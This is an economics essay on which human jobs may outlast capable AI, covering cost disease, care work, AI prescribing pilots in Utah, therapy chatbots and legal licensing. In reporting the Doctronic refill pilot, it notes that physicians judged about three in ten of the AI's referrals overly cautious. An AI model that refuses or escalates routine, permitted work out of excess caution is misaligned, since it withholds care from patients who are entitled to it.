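Behaviour is better evidence than opinion, and some jobs have survived for decades alongside machines that could do them. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, by Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, collects examples. The player piano dates from 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Tablets that let diners order and pay at the table reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect a fall of only 1 per cent over a decade. More expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets.

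These examples are weaker than they look. One reader replied to Ozimek that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are far fewer musicians per person. Ozimek also counts 3.2 million cashiers who have outlasted self-checkout, but self-checkout makes customers do the scanning, so some may choose a cashier just to avoid the work. He grants that cinema musicians disappeared when films gained sound, and that factories make nearly all furniture although craft fairs still sell the handmade kind, so demand for human work can last for a century and still employ very few people.

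Imas expects demand to grow because people will be richer. He relies on estimates by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of past shifts in spending between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. If so, the relational sector could expand even if machines improved at the same pace in every sector. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas estimates that the relational sector already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

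Trammell objects that a comparison of today's rich and poor holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn all of national income, since people would tire of ever more horses, cheese and yurts while a song took as much work as ever. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. In Trammell's formula, machine-made goods can supply at most ten units, and such inventions raise that ceiling. He also cites Coca-Cola, whose original recipe had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Its identity is unchanged, but other firms kept inventing alternatives.

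Human company also takes time that people could spend on something else. People might turn down a free hour with a human guide if a machine offered a much better one, just as few commuters would go back to a slow, bumpy horse even if the ride cost nothing.

Imas answers that performers are a poor comparison for nurses, teachers and therapists, and that today's rich already have a vast choice of machine-made goods and still pay for work done by people. Trammell's Mongolian example does fit singing better than nursing. But, as Trammell points out, nursing employs so many people today mainly because machines can't do it. Nobody knows how much of the pay in those 50 million jobs reflects a preference for people, which is the part that would survive capable machines.

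### A permanent floor of human work

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, derives lasting human work from what machines lack, whatever customers prefer. In this model every task uses two skills. "Distributional" skill is knowledge that a person or machine can learn from records, such as case law. "First-personal" skill comes from living through situations, as when a clinician notices that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not. The output of a task is

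q = (αD·sD^((σ−1)/σ) + αH·sH^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where sD and sH are the levels of distributional and first-personal skill, the two weights αD and αH add up to one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the skills.

Wong sets AI's first-personal skill at zero because a record can describe an experience without containing it. When σ is above one, AI can still do the task in a reduced form. With equal weights and σ at 2, its output is a quarter of what the same distributional skill would produce in a task that needed nothing else. Many customer enquiries are like this, since a correct answer makes up for missing warmth. When σ is below one, a zero in either skill makes output zero. Wong's example is telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Tasks of this second kind set a minimum amount of human work, which stays the same however cheap compute becomes.

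As compute gets cheaper, machines do every task outside the floor. Spending then moves to the floor, where the supply of human skill is limited, so cost disease raises the price of that skill. In Wong's main simulation, the floor contains half of all tasks, and the real price of first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its level before AI. The real price of distributional skill first falls by 6 per cent, then rises to about 3.3 times its old level because people doing floor tasks need knowledge too. If the floor contains 65 per cent of tasks, the price of first-personal skill rises to 2.6 times its old level, and if it contains 25 per cent, to about 15 times. Wong treats these sizes as open questions. The ranking of the two skills also reverses if the tasks on the floor depend mostly on knowledge from records.

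The model also assumes that one worker or one machine does the whole of each task, and that buyers do not readily replace floor tasks with others. But the assumption that AI has zero first-personal skill matters most. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, a person with one unit of each skill produces one unit of output. An AI with unlimited distributional skill would also produce one unit if it had half the person's first-personal skill, but only 0.02 if it had a hundredth. Yet the model gives each task to whoever delivers more output per dollar, so an AI with any first-personal skill above zero would take the task once compute was cheap enough, and the floor would disappear.

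Wong's data cover 746 American occupations and show that standard measures of exposure to AI mostly capture how cognitively complex a job is. One of these measures is almost unrelated to how much a job involves dealing with people once complexity is taken into account. This is a useful criticism of the measures, which put nurses and office clerks in the same group, but it does not test the zero, because it is not evidence about how well AI deals with a worried patient. The systems that recognise faked pain suggest that a machine can learn the outward signs of a feeling from recordings. The zero is easier to defend if patients want someone who has had the experience, but then the floor depends on their preference after all.

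### What buyers pay for

Experiments with real money can measure the preference. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in simple computer games with 1,025 Americans. Human designers improved a plain game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent, with no chance to test the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A randomly drawn price decided whether they bought, so they had no reason to misstate that amount.

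Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Games by 180 professionals from creative occupations also sold for less than the AI's. Buyers who knew each game's designer offered 6.0 cents more for the AI's games, and those who did not know offered 6.8 cents more, a difference that is not statistically significant. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

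This is strong evidence against a general premium for human-made goods, though an AI wrote the code in every game, and the human contribution was a few messages from a stranger. The evidence from music is more mixed. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human ones. Telling listeners that a song came from an AI lowered what they were willing to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. In another of the paper's experiments, which used only electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings.

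The premium is clearest for art. When Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 per cent. Buyers seem to have felt that an AI's work could always be reproduced. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when they believed a machine had made it. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, found in six studies that people prefer human labour more strongly when a product has symbolic meaning. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they did not have to spend any money.

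The paid experiments all sold things that someone had made rather than an hour of a person's time, which would be the purest case of cost disease. They therefore provide little evidence of what people would pay for a human nurse or a hearing conducted by a person.

### Companionship from machines

People seek emotional support largely because they want someone's attention. Chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai, which Susskind describes as tuned to each user's tastes, now offer a version of this support. Most friendship is unpaid, so an AI friend doesn't directly take anyone's job, but an AI adviser could, because counsellors, tutors and lawyers sell advice.

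*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people found the same kind of response less empathetic when they thought it came from an AI. It reports that AI support has an advantage only for people who chose it, but that receiving it shifts preferences even among those who did not. Some people have little choice because they are isolated or nobody is available when they need support. The shift supports Susskind's doubt about preferences: people who grow up asking machines for advice may not want a human adviser as much as their parents did.

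### Who pays for a person's time

A preference for human service creates jobs only if the people who hold it have money. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the owners of capital, who already have most of what they want, spend 20. At first, labour receives 60 per cent of income and output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Output falls to about 52, because most income now goes to the owners, who spend little of each extra dollar.

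Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely. Labour's share would probably fall more slowly and less far, governments would step in, and owners would find new things to buy, such as AI companions, virtual reality and longer lives. These purchases could keep the economy growing, but they would do little for nurses or waiters because they require hardly any human time.

If human services were the only paid work left, labour's share of income would depend on who owns the machines as well as on how much people like being served by humans. Suppose all the money spent on these services goes to the people who provide them. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income, and a fifth of that spending goes on one another's services. Owners spend 20 per cent of theirs, and two-fifths of that spending goes on human services, because richer people favour them. The labour share then settles at about 9 per cent.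 If everyone owned an equal part of the machines and spent as the workers do, it would be 18 per cent, even though nobody's taste for human service had grown. The fifth and the two-fifths are only illustrative, and 9 per cent of a much larger economy could still be good pay.

Owners also have limited time in which to be served. If 1 per cent of people owned everything and each of the others worked 35 hours a week serving them, each owner would have about 31 people serving them at any waking moment. If 10 per cent were owners, each would have about three. The first case resembles the great country houses, which Baumol noted even the wealthy no longer wanted to run. Trammell adds that the rich can also compete for status by owning companies or by being the wealthiest, as many already do. If wealth passes over time to those who prefer this kind of competition, a falling share of it will be spent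 on human service.

Cost disease can make the human version of a service a luxury. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Baumol's Sawdust* compares a therapist who charges $200 a session with an app that costs $10 a month. As the gap widens, the therapist has to dilute the service or accept a smaller market of wealthy clients. People who start with the app may never learn what it leaves out, so demand for therapists can shrink even among those who would have preferred one.

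Ozimek's optimism therefore depends on redistribution. He expects demand for personal service to surge if governments spread the gains from AI, and he would add a wage subsidy to raise the pay of the people who provide it. Imas suggests a public fund that gives everyone a stake in the returns to capital, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does on a small scale. Taxpayers already pay much of the bill for care, law and government, so a patient's wish for a human nurse creates a job only if taxpayers are willing to fund it.

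## Care: health, education and looking after people

Nurses, teachers and care assistants appear on almost every list of jobs expected to outlast AI, and care already supplies much of the job growth in rich countries. In the United States, private health care and social assistance (including child care and home help for elderly and disabled people) employed 23.9 million people in June 2026, about 15 per cent of payroll jobs outside farming. In July, total American payroll employment fell, while health care added 22,000 jobs. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), employment in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023.

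The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the growth to continue. It projects over 2.2 million more jobs in private health care and social assistance between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 9.5 per cent. Its previous projections, described in BLS (2026), were for about 2.0 million more jobs between 2024 and 2034, a rise of 8.4 per cent.

Health care's share of the American economy is projected to grow faster than the care sector's share of jobs. Health spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, or 18 per cent of GDP, and the federal government projects that it will reach $9.0 trillion, or 20.6 per cent, by 2034. That would raise its share of GDP by about a seventh. By the Bureau's figures, the care sector's share of jobs grows much less, from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. The two measures don't cover quite the same activities, since the jobs figure includes child care and leaves out public hospitals. But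 they suggest that the premise of lasting demand is safer for spending than for the number of jobs.

### Why the largest occupation pays so little

Home health and personal care aides, who help people wash, dress and eat, are the largest occupation in the American economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employers will need 847,300 more of them between 2025 and 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is more than the 752,100 office and administrative jobs the Bureau expects to disappear. Yet the median aide earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, or about $35,800 for a year of full-time work. A year earlier the median was $16.78 an hour, and aides' median annual pay was 29.5 per cent below the median for all jobs, according to *Home Health and Personal Care Aides salary*, a page that republishes the Bureau's data.

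Even if all 4.3 million aides had worked full-time throughout 2024, their pay would have totalled about $150 billion. That is half of one per cent of GDP and less than 3 per cent of health spending.

In Baumol's model, the progressive sector sets the wage, so carers' pay won't necessarily rise just because demand for care grows and machines can't help. The wage link also concerns how fast pay grows, so a job that starts 30 per cent below the median can stay 30 per cent below it for fifty years while the cost of the service rises as Baumol predicted. Aides' hourly pay rose by 2.6 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, a modest increase given how eager employers are to fill these jobs.

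The low pay has a lot to do with how easy the job is to enter. Aides typically need only a high school diploma, according to the BLS occupational profile, and some positions don't require one. Aides also leave often. *Texas Employment Trends 31-1121.00*, from the federal occupation database O*NET, projects about 765,800 openings for aides nationally each year until 2034, but growth of only about 74,000 jobs a year. The other nine-tenths of the openings replace people who move to different work or stop working. Employers seem to be filling these jobs by continually recruiting newcomers instead of paying enough to keep the aides they have.

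Easy entry into care work weakens the most encouraging forecast for hands-on workers. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, manual workers' wages end up 34 per cent higher than they would be without AI because former office workers can't easily take their jobs. But a laid-off clerk can become an aide with far less training than an electrician needs. A licence protects nurses, though more of their work consists of records, assessments and advice, which AI can do. So the link between productivity growth elsewhere and care wages is least reliable for the care workers whose tasks are hardest to automate.

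### The case for a much larger care sector

In 2026 the economists Alex Martin Richmond and Ronnie Chatterji argued that AGI could lead to a large expansion of care work. They note that many families already want help for an ageing parent, individual teaching for a child or regular therapy but can't afford it. If AI makes households richer and other goods cheaper, some of this unmet demand should turn into jobs.

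Most of the extra demand is expected to be for better education and health care, rather than more years of school or more hospital stays. Many parents want smaller classes, and patients may value longer appointments and a phone call after they go home. These improvements take a lot of people. Cutting the average American class size by a fifth would take about 920,000 more teachers. Giving the weakest quarter of pupils 90 hours of tutoring a year, in groups of three, would take about 400,000 tutors.

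Richmond and Chatterji support this with experiments on the effects of extra attention. In Tennessee's Project STAR, researchers randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes of about 15 or about 22. Pupils from the small classes did better at school, and at age 20 they were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college, from a base of 26.4 per cent. A 2024 analysis of 89 randomised studies of tutoring found an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 61st. The gains were largest when teachers or trained classroom assistants did the tutoring, at least three times a week and during the school day.

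The gains from small classes are real but expensive. Cutting class sizes from 22 to 15 for 330 pupils takes 22 teachers instead of 15. With the seven extra teachers, employed for as long as the small classes last, about six more of the pupils go to college. A rich society might well choose to pay for that, though tutoring probably gives a better return.

However, both sets of experiments compared more human attention with less. Neither compared a human tutor with a capable AI tutor, and the Tennessee experiment dates from the 1980s. They are good evidence that attention helps children learn, which supports the premise about demand, but they don't show that the attention has to come from a person. The finding about who tutors best also suggests that it may be hard to turn laid-off office workers into good tutors quickly.

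Richmond and Chatterji also expect cheaper care to create more demand for care. At Stanford's children's hospital, faster methods of reconstructing images cut some heart scans from about 90 minutes to 10. The hospital can scan more children, who wait less and need less anaesthesia, and someone has to explain the extra findings. But the hospital would have to do nine times as many scans to keep staff hours constant. If the price fell in proportion to scan time, and buyers responded as strongly as they did in the industries Nordhaus studied, there would be only about 4.7 times as many scans, and staff hours would fall by about half. Parents and insurers may respond differently, and explaining results would add some hours back.

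Richmond and Chatterji acknowledge that their argument depends on how institutions choose to use AI. A hospital with a faster scanner can scan more children or shrink its imaging department. An AI tutor can help a teacher who knows six pupils well, or justify putting sixty in a room. Software that writes up consultations can give doctors their evenings off or add another appointment to every hour. Richmond and Chatterji say ordinary demand would not produce enough care, because people often need it most when they can least afford it. They suggest tying some of the savings to patients' outcomes, setting staffing standards, and passing part of the gains on to workers' pay. They also want better-paid jobs with proper training and more public money for care, because basic care could stay inadequate if a small group of owners received most of the gains from AI.

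Their forecast is therefore also a proposal. Helland and Tabarrok found that American schools hired far more teachers per pupil after 1950, so public institutions have sometimes made this choice, but they did so when no machine could teach.

### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

Some parts of care are no longer stagnant, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

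In a breast screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent in the standard group, and gave no more false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a rate more than about a fifth higher with AI than with standard screening. Interim results in 2023 showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

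A 44 per cent cut means each reading covers about 1.8 times as many women as before. A progressive industry whose productivity grows 3 per cent a year would take about twenty years to improve that much. The software dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the trial is a conservative guide to what current systems could do. A radiologist still read every scan. The American Journal of Managed Care reports that Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, has said the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times.

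Gains like this are hard to find in national statistics. Haver Analytics notes that measured productivity in British health care was still below its pre-pandemic level despite larger budgets, and that shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic equipment can outweigh the benefit of new tools. A hospital that reads its scans twice as efficiently but has no free operating theatre treats no more patients. Productivity measures can also miss better results, since a count of women screened leaves out the extra cancers that radiologists find. The premise that care is stagnant therefore still roughly holds for the sector's totals, though no longer for some of the work within it.

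### Prescribing in Utah

AI is starting to take over the first opinion in Utah, whereas in Sweden it took over part of a second one. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

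The first agreement, with the company Doctronic, began in October 2025 and covers renewals of about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a person, and physicians judged about three in ten of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the programme only after it had started, called for its suspension in April 2026.

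In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals. The New York company Nolla Health may now use AI to diagnose mild acne and issue a new prescription for a cream or gel, without a doctor's visit. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe how the physicians' role shrinks in stages:

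| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | 200 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews each prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 100 |
| 3 | All later ones | A physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, plus every escalation or side effect | About 10 |

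To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. The system must turn away children, pregnant women and severe cases. A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record at every stage, so that physician's name appears on the prescription whether the physician's company reviews every case or one in ten.

If the pilot reaches its third stage, physicians will do about 95 per cent less reviewing per prescription than at the start. Very little of what remains is stagnant in Baumol's sense, because the service can grow with hardly any extra physician time. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, or about $60 a year. That limits what a dermatologist can charge for the same advice to patients who only want the right cream.

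Nolla chose acne partly because it is an easy case, but Utah's programme goes beyond acne. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Each agreement lasts at most a year, with up to two extensions, so the state could still restore the old rules.

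The state's main justification is a shortage of care. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and that automatic renewals free clinicians for patients with more complex needs. In the short run, AI may therefore add care where there was none, without any clinician losing a job. But AI could also meet some of the unmet demand on which Richmond and Chatterji rely before that demand creates any human jobs.

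### Therapy by chatbot

Therapy is technically among the kinds of care most exposed to AI because it consists almost entirely of conversation, with no physical tasks such as lifting patients or finding a vein. But unlike in reading scans, the practitioner's attention seems to be the whole service. People tend to find a reply less empathetic when they believe it came from an AI, but they can get one at any hour for almost nothing.

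Much of the protection for human therapists comes from licensing law, and states set different limits on AI. Utah's 2025 law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with users' personal information. The Utah Office of AI Policy says the law also gave companies a defined path to offer these tools. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork.

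An earlier Utah agreement shows how hard it is to keep support separate from therapy. In December 2024 the state approved ElizaChat, an app meant to improve teenagers' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must refer severe cases to trusted adults, and if the app strays into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist, the company has 30 days to correct it. The correction period suggests the state expected this to happen sometimes.

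These laws govern products that companies offer as mental health care, so a ban on AI therapy does little to stop an anxious person from asking a general-purpose chatbot the same questions. A licensing rule can therefore preserve the profession while many of its potential clients go elsewhere, much as households turned from domestic servants to washing machines.

Some of psychiatrists' routine work is also moving to AI. Under another Utah agreement, the company Legion Health uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a clinician must check each of the first 250 requests before renewal, and the AI must match the clinician's decision more than 98 per cent of the time. Clinicians then review the next 1,000 after renewal, with a threshold of 99 per cent, before the company may move to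 checking only a sample.

### Care robots in 2026

Robots that do bodily care are still rare even in Japan, which has an ageing population, a shrinking workforce and generous subsidies for care technology. In residential care homes there, 66.7 per cent use a bed sensor every day, but only 9.1 per cent use a transfer aid, a device that helps staff move a person between bed and wheelchair, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). The government subsidises transfer aids more heavily than sensors, so price can't be the only obstacle.

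Most of the newer machines do chores around the resident. Seo (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, describes a Japanese robot that shakes out T-shirts and lays them flat. Its developers want robots to take over the tasks that care staff don't have to do themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* that a humanoid on wheels has carried dishes on a tray in a trial at a Nagoya hospital. The care-home operator Charm Care is investing 300 million yen, a small sum for a listed company, in the humanoid maker donut robotics. The two firms have been experimenting together since July 2026, according to APOC Wire's press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

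In China, robots have been used for companionship before bodily care. For *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) visited a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play chess with the residents. Their article appeared in the state newspaper Global Times and reads like promotion, so it offers little evidence of how residents feel after a year of this. Still, the example doesn't fit the common assumption that machines will do the heavy work and leave companionship to people. Conversation and games need mostly software, while washing a frail person needs hands that are both strong and gentle.

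In a Chinese business article on China's shortage of 5.5 million care workers, Wang (2026) argues that the market for care robots will grow quickly once care homes, families and insurers can calculate what a robot is worth to them, however human it looks. Aides' low wages make it harder for a robot to be worth its price. At an aide's wage of $17.21 an hour, a robot that saves two hours of work a day saves about $12,500 a year, which has to cover the cost of buying, repairing and supervising it.

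### Which tasks are likely to stay human

Washing, dressing, feeding and lifting people are the tasks least likely to be automated soon, because robots still do them badly. Keeping order in a class of small children is similar, since it requires someone in the room who can intervene. How long people keep doing this work depends on how far robotics lags behind software, and models of that gap give anything from a few years to several decades.

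AI can already produce suitable words for telling a family that treatment has failed or sitting with a frightened patient, so these tasks stay human only if people want a person there and somebody pays for the time. Human roles in diagnosis, prescribing and therapy depend partly on licensing rules, and Utah has shown that a state can waive such a rule for one company and one condition at a time.

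Other work is already moving to AI, including reading scans, renewing stable prescriptions, watching over sleeping care home residents and writing up notes. In schools, this work includes preparing lessons, translating material for parents and finding out where each pupil has fallen behind.

Most care jobs mix these kinds of task, so the effect on staffing depends on how much of each they involve. Suppose a ward nurse spends 40 per cent of each shift on records, monitoring and routine checks, and the rest with patients. If AI takes over all of the first part during the next ten years, each nurse can look after 1.67 times as many patients without spending less time with each one. The ward's productivity grows by about 5 per cent a year over the decade. After that, only the time with patients remains, so productivity stops growing and cost disease applies in full.

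The hospital can use that gain to employ 40 per cent fewer nurses for the same patients, or it can keep all its nurses and give each patient 67 per cent more nursing time. A hospital that earns a fixed fee per patient has a reason to cut nurses, unless its funder requires a minimum number on each ward.

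## Law: lawyers, judges and liability

Highly capable AI could do nearly all legal work, so any lasting human role will exist mostly because rules require it. Licensing rules reserve legal practice for qualified people. Professional duties and malpractice liability make a lawyer answer for a document even if AI wrote it. Constitutions and statutes require, or at least seem to require, human judges.

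AI already speeds up much legal work. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or without AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent, and quality also improved. A 34 per cent gain cuts a ten-hour task to about seven and a half hours, and a 140 per cent gain cuts it to about four. Students using o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those using Vincent made about as many such errors as those working alone. Practising lawyers might gain less than students, but o1-preview dates from 2024 and current systems are far better.

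Faster work does not necessarily make legal help cheaper. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that rules, the contest between opposing lawyers, and the limited time of judges and clients can keep prices from falling.

### Licences

American states forbid unlicensed people to apply legal knowledge to someone else's circumstances, and in some states doing so is a felony. New York has a check-box form for people sued by debt collectors, but one of the defences it lists is "laches", which means that the other side waited too long to sue. Upsolve, a non-profit, began training volunteers to explain the form, and a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected their advice. An appeals court then threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test. AI could explain the form to everyone who needs it at almost no cost,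 but an organisation offering such a tool might face the same legal risk as the volunteers.

The risk of unauthorised-practice claims can deter a company even if it never loses in court. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced such claims in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey. As with therapy, though, licensing does little to stop a defendant from asking a general-purpose chatbot what laches means. The rules mainly hold back services built specifically for legal help, which would probably be more reliable.

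State supreme courts usually have final authority over these rules, and they have both loosened and tightened them. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm or share its fees, and the number of businesses authorised under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment but later raised its entry requirements, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints in all, but lawyers and commerce groups had petitioned both courts to limit the experiments.

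Utah's officials have been more willing to waive medical rules for AI than rules for lawyers, despite the medical licensing board's objections. This may be because a court made up entirely of lawyers controls the rules for lawyers.

Seven states have created a new tier of legal provider below lawyers, and ten more are considering one. These providers are people, so the reform would add human jobs while reducing lawyers' control over legal work. Thomson Reuters' *Scaling Justice* argues that reform should go further because consumer protection and product liability law already guard against harm from AI legal services.

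### Answering for the work

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what is in it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in 2024 that lawyers must check AI output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.

A lawyer's duty to check AI drafts limits how much time AI can save. If a brief takes ten hours to write and a lawyer needs two hours to check an AI draft properly, the work can go at most five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. The checking time is stagnant in Baumol's sense as long as the standard of checking stays the same.

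The standard of care for lawyers can change without new legislation. Malpractice liability depends on whether a lawyer took reasonable care, which is judged partly by what other competent lawyers do. If AI drafts come to contain fewer errors than those of junior lawyers, light checking may become normal, and a lawyer who refuses to use AI might one day have to explain why.

Liability also doesn't strictly need a human lawyer, since a company can be the party that the client sues and that pays. Joseph Avery and colleagues have proposed letting non-lawyers, including AI systems, provide any legal service except representing clients in court, with negligence suits to keep quality up. England went part of the way in May 2025, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. Named solicitors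 remain accountable for everything the system produces, so the firm still needs them, though perhaps very few per case.

### The requirement of a human judge

Human judges have the firmest protection in the American federal courts. Curl and colleagues think Article III of the Constitution, which establishes those courts, probably requires human judges, and amending it takes the approval of three-quarters of the states. However, state courts hear the great majority of American cases, under their own constitutions and statutes. In 1976 the Supreme Court also let Kentucky use judges with no legal training for minor criminal cases, because a convicted defendant could have a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer.

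A rule that a judge must preside does not guarantee that the judge will spend much time on a case. Before AI could write a judgment, debt collection suits in the United States had grown from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and some state courts were passing cases to assistants or running "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. More than 70 per cent of defendants in these suits lose by default because they never respond.

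People can also agree to settle disputes outside the courts, and many contracts already send them to private arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator. According to the association's announcement (AAA-ICDR, 2025), the service takes two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The law firm Aceris Law reports that its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards.

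The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the arbitration procedure. The AI first summarises the parties' submissions, and the parties review the summaries to see whether it has understood their arguments and comment on them. The AI then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator examines the reasoning and revises the result if necessary. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* adds that both sides must choose the service, and that the human arbitrator signs the award and remains responsible for it.

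It is unsettled whether American law would allow an arbitration award with no human arbitrator. One pair of scholars considers AI arbitration consistent with the Federal Arbitration Act, while another scholar argues that the Act's pronouns, such as "he or they", presuppose human arbitrators. Congress could settle the question with an ordinary statute. Whatever the moral case for being judged by a person, the legal protection of a human judge is therefore strong in a federal trial and much weaker when a contractor's dispute over an unpaid invoice goes to arbitration.

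### Jobs and fees so far

Employment in American legal services rose by 1.8 per cent in the year to July 2026, to 1.2452 million, while total payrolls fell that month, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that the sector added another 2,400 jobs in October. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) found that large firms' rates were 7.0 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* attributes firms' good start to the year to record rate rises, strong demand and higher productivity.

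Cost disease alone would not explain why lawyers' hourly rates are rising faster than pay in general. It predicts that the two rise about equally fast, and American hourly pay rose by about 3 per cent over the past year. The extra increase seems to have another cause, perhaps that each hour now achieves more, or that clients find it hard to judge quality and treat a high price as a sign of it.

The industry's statistics are a poor guide to whether AI saves time, because law firms count output in hours. "Demand" in the Thomson Reuters index means billable hours, which rose by 2.7 per cent in the first quarter, and "productivity" means billable hours per lawyer, which fell by 0.4 per cent. If a firm used AI to do the same work in half the time, both measures would appear to fall by half.

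Hourly billing also weakens firms' incentive to save time. Among small and midsized American firms, those billing only by the hour outnumber those charging only flat fees by nearly five to one, and flat fees lost ground over the past year (Ambrogi, 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*). A firm that cuts a ten-hour job to six hours has to raise its rate by two-thirds to earn the same fee, which takes about seven and a half years if rates rise 7 per cent a year.

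Firms have had some room to save time with AI without losing money, because clients don't pay for all the hours that lawyers work. LawSites' *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026) cites an industry report that firms realise only 85.6 per cent of the value of the time put in by associates, their salaried junior lawyers. This may be one reason employment has held up so far, but the unpaid part is only about a seventh of associates' time, and the law students in the trial saved a larger share than that on most tasks.

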